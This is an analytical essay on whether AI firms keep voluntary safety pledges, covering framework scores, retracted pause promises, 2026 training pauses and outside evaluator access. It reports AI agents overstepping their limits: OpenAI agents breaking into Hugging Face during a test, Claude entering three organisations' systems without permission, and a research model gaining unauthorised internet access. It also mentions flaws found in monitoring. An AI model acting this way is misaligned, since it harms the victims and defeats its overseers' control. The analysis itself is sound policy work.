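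After that burst, firms stopped publishing new frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 in March 2025. METR counted the same 12 that December, and its page still gave that number on 20 November 2026.

IBM and Samsung have a partial defence. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and a firm without one has no severe frontier risk to set a threshold for. But the promise to publish has no exception for such firms, and Naver and Magic published frameworks although their models aren't among the world's most capable either.

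Mistral is harder to excuse. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, gave it an F for its safety framework and recommended that it publish a full one. Mistral replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-source developers. Because anyone can download Mistral's models, its business customers can add the safety controls that suit them. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a full framework. Meta was also releasing its weights publicly when it published one. A company that releases weights arguably needs thresholds more, since it can't withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

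The sources disagree about whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a framework. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reported that it had published one and was still putting it into practice. METR listed it as having none, and by July 2026 the institute's index also reported that Z.ai had no published framework. The institute's later entry is probably right, and the table follows it.

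### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline with a document that leaves out what it promised to include. In its December 2025 edition, METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine common elements. All 12 describe safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy, and 11 cover the security of model weights. Only seven commit the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, and weaker testing could make a dangerous model look safe.

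The Seoul text required firms to set thresholds and be willing to stop. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, though not for the same firms each time. Cohere has none of the three. Naver would halt deployment but has no capability thresholds, while xAI and Amazon have thresholds and would halt deployment but not development. Only six of the 20 signatories have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

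Even six may be generous, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how strong it was. (Several of these firms have since weakened their promises to pause.) Meta, for example, promises to "stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk, which is about as firm as these documents get. But it defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model would help the attacker just as much, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praises Meta for basing its thresholds on outcomes, but criticizes it for setting the trigger for action too high and leaving unclear who would decide.

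The Midas Project, a technology industry watchdog, applied a stricter test just after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker divided the pledge into five components and gave each of the 16 original signatories a letter grade. The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had missed at least one component. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade, and six firms got an F. The group credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers, but it found all the thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

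Four of those ten firms had published nothing, so the other six, including Meta, fell short mostly because of the content of their documents. The letter grades are a campaign group's opinion of the firms as of February 2025. The count of missed components is more reliable, and METR's comparison, which gives no grades, also suggests that most signatories left out part of what they had promised.

### SaferAI's scores

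The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Siméon Campos, who led that proposal, also co-wrote the study.

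The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures whether it is within that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

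A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the company doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it gives limited information, and 75% that it gives substantial detail with minor gaps. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher first scored three dimensions and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all 780 scores. They published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can point to the line it thinks they misread.

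| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
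| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |

SaferAI measured the frameworks against an ideal that no signatory had agreed to. Its percentages therefore aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 53% for the White House commitments, and Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean that the company broke two-thirds of its Seoul promise.

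G42's third place also needs a caveat. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and a company advised by its assessor will probably score well even if the assessor is honest.

### One criterion in detail

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it is willing to accept, for each kind of danger. Anthropic's framework of May 2025, the version that SaferAI scored, uses typical wording in stating that its safeguards "are intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". This sentence doesn't specify what level is acceptable, so it couldn't settle a dispute between the company and a critic who thought a released model was too dangerous.

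Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, though the criterion isn't especially demanding. A company can describe its limit in words, for example as a scenario it will not allow, instead of giving a number. For companies that want a number, Stelling and colleagues suggest measuring economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for chemical and biological weapons.

A checkable clause might commit the company to withholding any model that it estimates would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) The clause specifies the harm, its size, its probability and the period. The company would then have to translate it into things it can measure. SaferAI's method uses two kinds of measurement: a key risk indicator, which tracks how dangerous the model is, and a key control indicator, which tracks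 how well the safeguards work.

For instance, the company might give novices a set of laboratory tasks and compare those using the model with those using only a search engine. If the model's users complete twice as many tasks, the company must show that its safeguards stop at least 99% of expert attempts to get such help. If the safeguards stop only 90%, it must hold the model back. The framework should also explain why 99% keeps the risk within the stated tolerance, because otherwise the company could choose whatever figure its safeguards reached.

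None of this would make the estimate reliable. Nobody can observe a one-in-10,000 chance directly, and METR points out that there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. A company could also be too optimistic about its own model. But outsiders could challenge a stated number and the reasoning behind it, and see if the company later raised the number.

On this point, the low scores do suggest that firms have not kept their Seoul promise. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached.

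### Where the frameworks are weakest

Companies scored almost nothing for finding unfamiliar dangers. Most frameworks cover two to four known categories, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and none sets out a process for discovering new ones. The frameworks also offer little protection against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. For this risk, they mostly describe research that the company hopes to do.

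Companies' policies are vaguest about the most important decisions. Companies write that they "may consider" an action, or will take it "as appropriate", even when the action is to stop development. They often don't make clear who has the final decision. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still comply with their own policies.

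Few companies give anyone the job of challenging the people who want to release a model. Only Anthropic describes a role like chief risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be better at helping a company improve its own risk management than at helping outsiders hold it to account. That conclusion is fair but somewhat kind to the companies, since accountability is one of the Seoul text's three intended outcomes.

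Some low scores come from a disagreement about which risks matter. When Cohere signed in Seoul, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry's growing attention to disinformation, data security and bias, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Cohere's framework accordingly concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code. It leaves out models that copy themselves, because Cohere considers research on that danger immature. This approach earns little credit under SaferAI's criteria. Cohere may be right about its own products, but it promised in Seoul to publish a framework "focused on severe risks".

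### Is it too early to expect more?

The companies' defenders can reply that AI risk management is only a few years old, while aviation and nuclear power had decades, and many accidents, to develop the practices that SaferAI uses as its standard. Stelling and colleagues largely accept this, calling their criteria aspirational and writing that the low scores may be natural for such a young field.

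They also make a comparison that doesn't rely on other industries. They took the best score that any of the 12 companies achieved on each criterion and added these up. A company with all of these best scores would get 54%, three times the median. AI companies wrote all the provisions that earned these scores, so an AI company could write any of them.

The 54% is probably a little high, because taking the best of 12 scores on each of 65 criteria picks up some that the researchers marked too generously. A company might also have good reasons not to adopt every provision its rivals have. But the gap is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

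The defence is much stronger for some dimensions than for others. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the imaginary company would score only 39%. Nobody yet knows how to turn a test result into a reliable probability of catastrophe, so it's reasonable to blame the state of the science. In governance, the imaginary company would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. A company doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer, let its auditors examine safety decisions or write down who can stop a release. Banks and airlines worked out how to do these things long ago, and AI companies could copy them now.

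The frameworks have changed since SaferAI scored them, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026. For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to early June. The index found fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as legal deadlines approached, but described them as having "weak teeth", with some still lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker. Anthropic's framework got the highest grade, a B-, followed by OpenAI's with a C+, Google DeepMind's with a C, Meta's with a C- and xAI's with a D. Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But SaferAI, using a different method, also put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places and xAI last of these five.

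### Publishing a framework is not the same as following it

A company can publish a framework that isn't good, or publish a good one and not follow it. There is solid evidence on which companies have published frameworks, because anyone can look for the document. The evidence on quality is reasonable, though it depends on what the assessor considers a good framework. SaferAI checked only whether a company describes a process, not whether the process would work. There is hardly any independent evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks.

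Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic and xAI both reported that they had fully implemented most of what their frameworks describe. The institute recorded OpenAI's implementation as still in progress and could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got. A company can also report this more easily if its framework requires little, and xAI scored 5% on risk treatment, the lowest of the 12.

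The public record on xAI doesn't fit well with its answer. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues note exceeded those thresholds in tests of cyberattack ability. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out. xAI had labelled the earlier document a draft, so it hadn't strictly broken a rule, and nothing public shows that Grok 4's results were the reason for the change. But xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing its test results.

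Outsiders caught these lapses only because they could see that the model card was missing and could compare the two published versions of the framework. If a company skipped an internal review or let an executive overrule the safety team, its published framework would look the same. Stelling and colleagues therefore admit that their scores may underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate a careless one that writes well, and that outsiders can't distinguish the two without independent audits.

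## Do firms keep a promise when it becomes costly?

A company that already writes model cards gives up very little by promising to publish them. If it promises to stop training a model, or to set aside a fifth of its computing power for safety research, it gives up much more, because rivals can use the time to overtake it. Some numbers make it easier to assess Wildeford's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma.

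### Why breaking a promise can pay

Suppose two firms have each promised to finish testing a model before releasing it. The table shows one firm's payoff for each combination of choices, and the other firm faces the same payoffs. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | Rival keeps its promise | Rival breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its promise | 3 | 1 |
| Firm breaks its promise | 4 | 2 |

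The firm gains 1 by breaking its promise, whatever the rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps its promise, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival breaks it. The rival reasons in the same way, so both break their promises and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept them.

If a firm that breaks the promise also loses an amount *p*, through a fine, lost customers or staff who resign, breaking it brings 4 − *p* or 2 − *p*. When *p* is more than 1, keeping the promise is the better choice whatever the rival does, but only if the firm expects someone to notice a broken promise. If outsiders catch only one broken promise in four, *p* must be more than 4 to have the same effect.

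Repetition can also help. Suppose each firm keeps its promise until the other breaks one, and then neither keeps its promise again. A firm that breaks its promise gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*), which is at least 1 when *d* is at least one half. So two patient firms could keep their promises without an outside penalty if each can see what the other is doing. But a firm that expects the winner of the race to take everything has little reason to be patient.

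In practice, a firm gains more from breaking a promise when its rivals are close, and loses more from breaking one after a public accident. AI companies have experienced both since 2023.

### OpenAI's 20% of compute

OpenAI made the promise that is easiest to quantify about two weeks before the White House commitments. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

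Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this compute. By then, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, less than a year into its planned four years. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it, but he didn't explain what had happened to the 20%.

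OpenAI has a technical defence, because it pledged the compute to a problem rather than to a particular team and said at the time that it expected many teams to contribute. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI set no yearly amounts in the announcement. But it gave outsiders no way to check this defence, and the people who spoke to Fortune were describing the team that the company had called its "chief basic research bet" on the problem.

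The pledge should also have become easier to keep over time. It covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it shrank as a share of the total whenever the company bought more chips. It was presumably hardest to keep in the first year, when chips were scarce and product teams couldn't use the ones the safety team was using. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how it divided them. In the terms of the game, OpenAI had a lot to gain from breaking the promise and little chance of getting caught, at least until people who knew the team began talking to reporters.

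### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google delayed a report it had promised to publish. It had told the White House that it would report on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of every significant new model it released, and in Seoul it had promised to be open about how it was carrying out its safety commitments. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

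Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the model, so any danger the tests might reveal was already present. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

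Google published its report a few weeks late, which is a much smaller failure than leaving a safety team without its chips. But a reporting promise should make a firm hold back a leading model until its paperwork is ready, even if that takes three weeks. Google avoided the wait by relying on a distinction between kinds of release that the commitments never spelled out. The letter brought bad publicity, but only five months after the release, too late to affect the decision.

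### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing models that were still too dangerous after OpenAI had added safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI said that before loosening its safeguards, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

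A conditional promise can still be a strong one. In the repeated game, "I'll keep my promise as long as you keep yours" makes cooperation possible because each firm knows that breaking its promise would end the other's restraint. But the argument works best with two firms that care about each other's response. With a dozen developers, one careless company can release all the others from their promises, and it may not mind if they follow its example. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable, with little more to go on than the rival's system card.

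The requirement to announce an adjustment is the best part of the clause because it makes a retreat visible, and therefore more likely to damage the company's reputation.

### Anthropic drops its unconditional pause

The largest retreat so far came from Anthropic, which had made one of the strictest promises. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the key sentence, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. GovAI, a research institute that studies AI governance, describes this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards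 in place before the next level.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt whatever other firms do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues, as in the game above, that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

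Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. Some reports left this out and said that the company had simply dropped its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, for example, contrasted the old "binary trigger" with more flexible responses.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
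| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

So Anthropic has promised to hold back when it has no close rival, or when all its close rivals are careful too. The appendix requires no delay when a close rival is careless, which is when a pause would hurt the company most and perhaps when the world would be in most danger. The promised delays also depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. It says it will have to use its "best judgment", so an outsider would find it very hard to show that the company should have paused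 and didn't.

This is hard to reconcile with the promise firms made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds. But the Seoul text does let firms change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and Anthropic explained its change at length.

### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) first lists what worked in the old one, then explains what didn't. According to the company, the old policy pushed its staff to build better safeguards, including automated filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company switched on the third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks soon after the first version of Anthropic's policy.

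Anthropic found the thresholds much harder to use than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk from them is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a longer trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway in unclear cases, but it found that its own uncertainty was a poor argument for persuading other companies and governments to act.

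The higher safety levels posed another problem. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy and that it preferred to change the promise openly before reaching those levels.

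Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview with *TIME*, quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments hadn't seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company replaced the old promise with new reporting duties. It must publish a risk report every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, submit it to outside reviewers who may criticise it publicly. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed one of these goals on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop a method that finds ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. This is weak evidence, because the company both set the goal and judged the result. Still,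 it met a nonbinding goal that had a date and a test, while the compute that OpenAI had "dedicated" apparently never reached its safety team.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies began pausing voluntarily less than six months after the newsletter Transformer headlined its article on version 3.0 "The end of voluntary pauses". The table lists the main cases and shows whether the company or press reports linked each pause to a threshold in a safety framework.

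| Date in 2026 | Company | What stopped | What prompted it | Written threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter controls | The company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Yes |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | None cited |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training in some environments | Unauthorised actions by Claude | None cited |
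| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model's unauthorised access to the internet | None cited |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None cited |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, for at least six weeks | A decision to require stronger safeguards first | None cited |

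OpenAI's pause on 7 August is the exception. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that the company had stopped the work that did not meet its strengthened controls. "Critical" is a level in OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards while a model at that level is still in development. The framework seems to have worked as intended, although the pause came a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had other reasons to be careful.

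Incidents prompted most of the others. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, an article in the Russian magazine Profile, reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold after that. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the compute used by the monitored models. It took on this large safety expense without having promised to, although it reportedly never delivered the compute it promised its safety team in 2023.

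Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude entered three organisations' systems without permission. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety guardrails. It then disclosed that it had paused training in some environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models.

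OpenAI's next pause, which was short but broad, began on 20 September after a research model gained limited internet access that it wasn't supposed to have, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the company resumed work 11 days later. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and repaired the weaknesses they found. It now trains its frontier models on stored copies of web pages, with no live internet access. Giving up live access may prove a bigger sacrifice than the 11-day pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

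Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive decision of these months, because a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised.

### Anthropic's November delay

The last case is the only one in which the company says that nothing had gone wrong. On 30 November, only 11 days after Anthropic's shares started trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays "costly".

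The company gave some evidence that the delay was more than symbolic. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's account that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, that more than 100 other employees were following, and that the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that it will make up for part of the lost time.

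Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) notes that Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days if a law required it. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

The company was under pressure even without an incident. The delay followed a summer of break-ins, Amodei's own public campaign to slow the industry down, and a stock-market listing that brought closer scrutiny. A company that wants Congress to bind its competitors also gains credibility by restraining itself first. The delay was still real, but these circumstances make it hard to say what the company would have done in a quieter year.

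Some critics think the delay is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction. But he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate an international deal. If he's right, six weeks makes almost no difference to the risk, though the delay is still evidence of whether a company can bear the disadvantage of acting alone.

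The 2026 record complicates Anthropic's argument in February that it couldn't commit to pausing unilaterally. Nine months later, it paused unilaterally. The two positions are consistent, because a firm can choose to do something that it won't promise to do. But OpenAI stopped work for two weeks in August and 11 days in September without obviously becoming uncompetitive, so short pauses are evidently feasible. However, no company has tried a year-long pause, which the original promise might have required.

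### Letting evaluators in

On 12 September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman made nearly the same promise for OpenAI. This makes a useful test because the two firms are rivals and both had begun to carry out the promise by late November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, attributes the spread of such promises to a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to avoid losing staff, customers or favourable coverage. When new recruits say that a practice attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In the game, this adds a reward for keeping a promise, which has the same effect as a penalty for breaking it. Altman's quick response fits the theory, but the terms that OpenAI later agreed to are a weaker fit.

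Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has described its terms in detail, so the table compares them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
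|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside a few fixed categories | If staff outside an approved list make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
| Publishing | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
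| Objecting to redactions | METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Using what staff say | No special rule reported | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

The terms for METR come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Most of the terms for Apollo come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

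Anthropic has largely kept this promise, but METR can't see customer data, privileged communications with lawyers or some details of how the models are built. METR is also the only evaluator so far with this level of access. Groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need the company's approval before they publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* questions how independent the evaluators can be. Anthropic answers that they must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it financially. The arrangement is also very new, and it won't be properly tested until METR wants to publish something that embarrasses Anthropic.

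OpenAI has partly kept its promise. Its assessors get model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. She says only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages.

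OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. OpenAI's terms are already better than those of a trial in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators couldn't disclose what the company had redacted.

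Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. The Accord provides for an outside auditor, not employee-like access, so it is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise, and a firm that has made two overlapping promises can cite the weaker one.

### Honest learning, or a promise that binds nobody?

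Companies that revise their promises say they have learned something. In Anthropic's case this is partly true. Its staff wrote the first policy when language models mostly answered questions in a chat window, and they had to guess what tests would show about models that didn't exist yet. They guessed wrong about how clear the results would be. A company that kept following a badly designed rule just to appear consistent would waste effort it could spend on safety.

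Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives another defence. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. On this view, people who thought Anthropic had bound itself irrevocably had misread the document.

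The defence is accurate, but it supports much of the critics' case. If the promise to pause always contained an exception for careless rivals, it was never as unconditional as it sounded. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that the company had technically reserved the right to change the policy, but still says it has abandoned an experiment in voluntary self-government. He writes that Anthropic will now do whatever it thinks is right, and that outsiders must decide how far to trust its judgement. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that the old policy never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because the decision ultimately depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

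Amodei's November essay has the same problem. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This may well be sincere, but the promise depends on what the person making it believes, so nobody else can tell when it applies.

Only some of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 count as learning. It had to run its tests to discover that they were ambiguous, and it learned that governments would move more slowly than it had hoped. But it knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its earlier policies had already accounted for careless ones. By 2026, though, the next safety levels were closer and looked very expensive. When a company withdraws a promise just before it becomes expensive to keep, it's reasonable to doubt that the company would ever have kept it.

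A company can leave a promise open to revision and still limit how it makes changes. It could, for instance, announce each change six months before it takes effect, or exempt any model already in training from the change. It could then learn from experience but couldn't drop a rule just before it applied. Anthropic requires only that it publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 appeared and took effect on the same day, and Anthropic had issued four further revisions by 8 July. It does publish marked-up comparisons for most versions, so readers can see what changed.

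### Which promises held

Firms mostly kept promises that were specific, manageable and visible from outside. Anthropic built the safeguards for its third safety level and gave METR access on roughly the terms it had described. Firms failed to keep promises whose demands were large, open-ended or badly timed, such as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, an unconditional pause, and a safety report ready on the day of a competitive release. OpenAI partly kept its promise on evaluators. It was more reliable about having evaluators there, which outsiders could easily check, than about how much they would see, which was harder to check.

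Companies had not promised most of the costly restraint they showed in 2026. The break-ins angered victims, prompted official investigations and worried customers, which made it harder to carry on as before, and the companies stopped for a while. They may also have been alarmed themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that outsiders can't easily see. The same seems true of OpenAI. These few cases come from two of the richest developers, so they don't show what a smaller firm would do.

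Pausing after an incident is a poor substitute for pausing at a threshold, because the company stops only once something has gone wrong. The break-ins of 2026 were serious but recoverable, and the companies had time to repair their defences. There might be no such warning before a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, and the original promises to pause were meant mainly for dangers of that kind.

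## Do commitments change what firms do, or record what they already did?

A company can keep a promise without doing anything new, and critics suspect that this is usually what happens. Officials need firms to sign, so they negotiate the text of a pledge with them. Each firm resists terms that would force it to change, and the terms that remain mostly describe what the firms already do. If so, a high rate of compliance shows only that the pledge accurately described the firms' existing practices.

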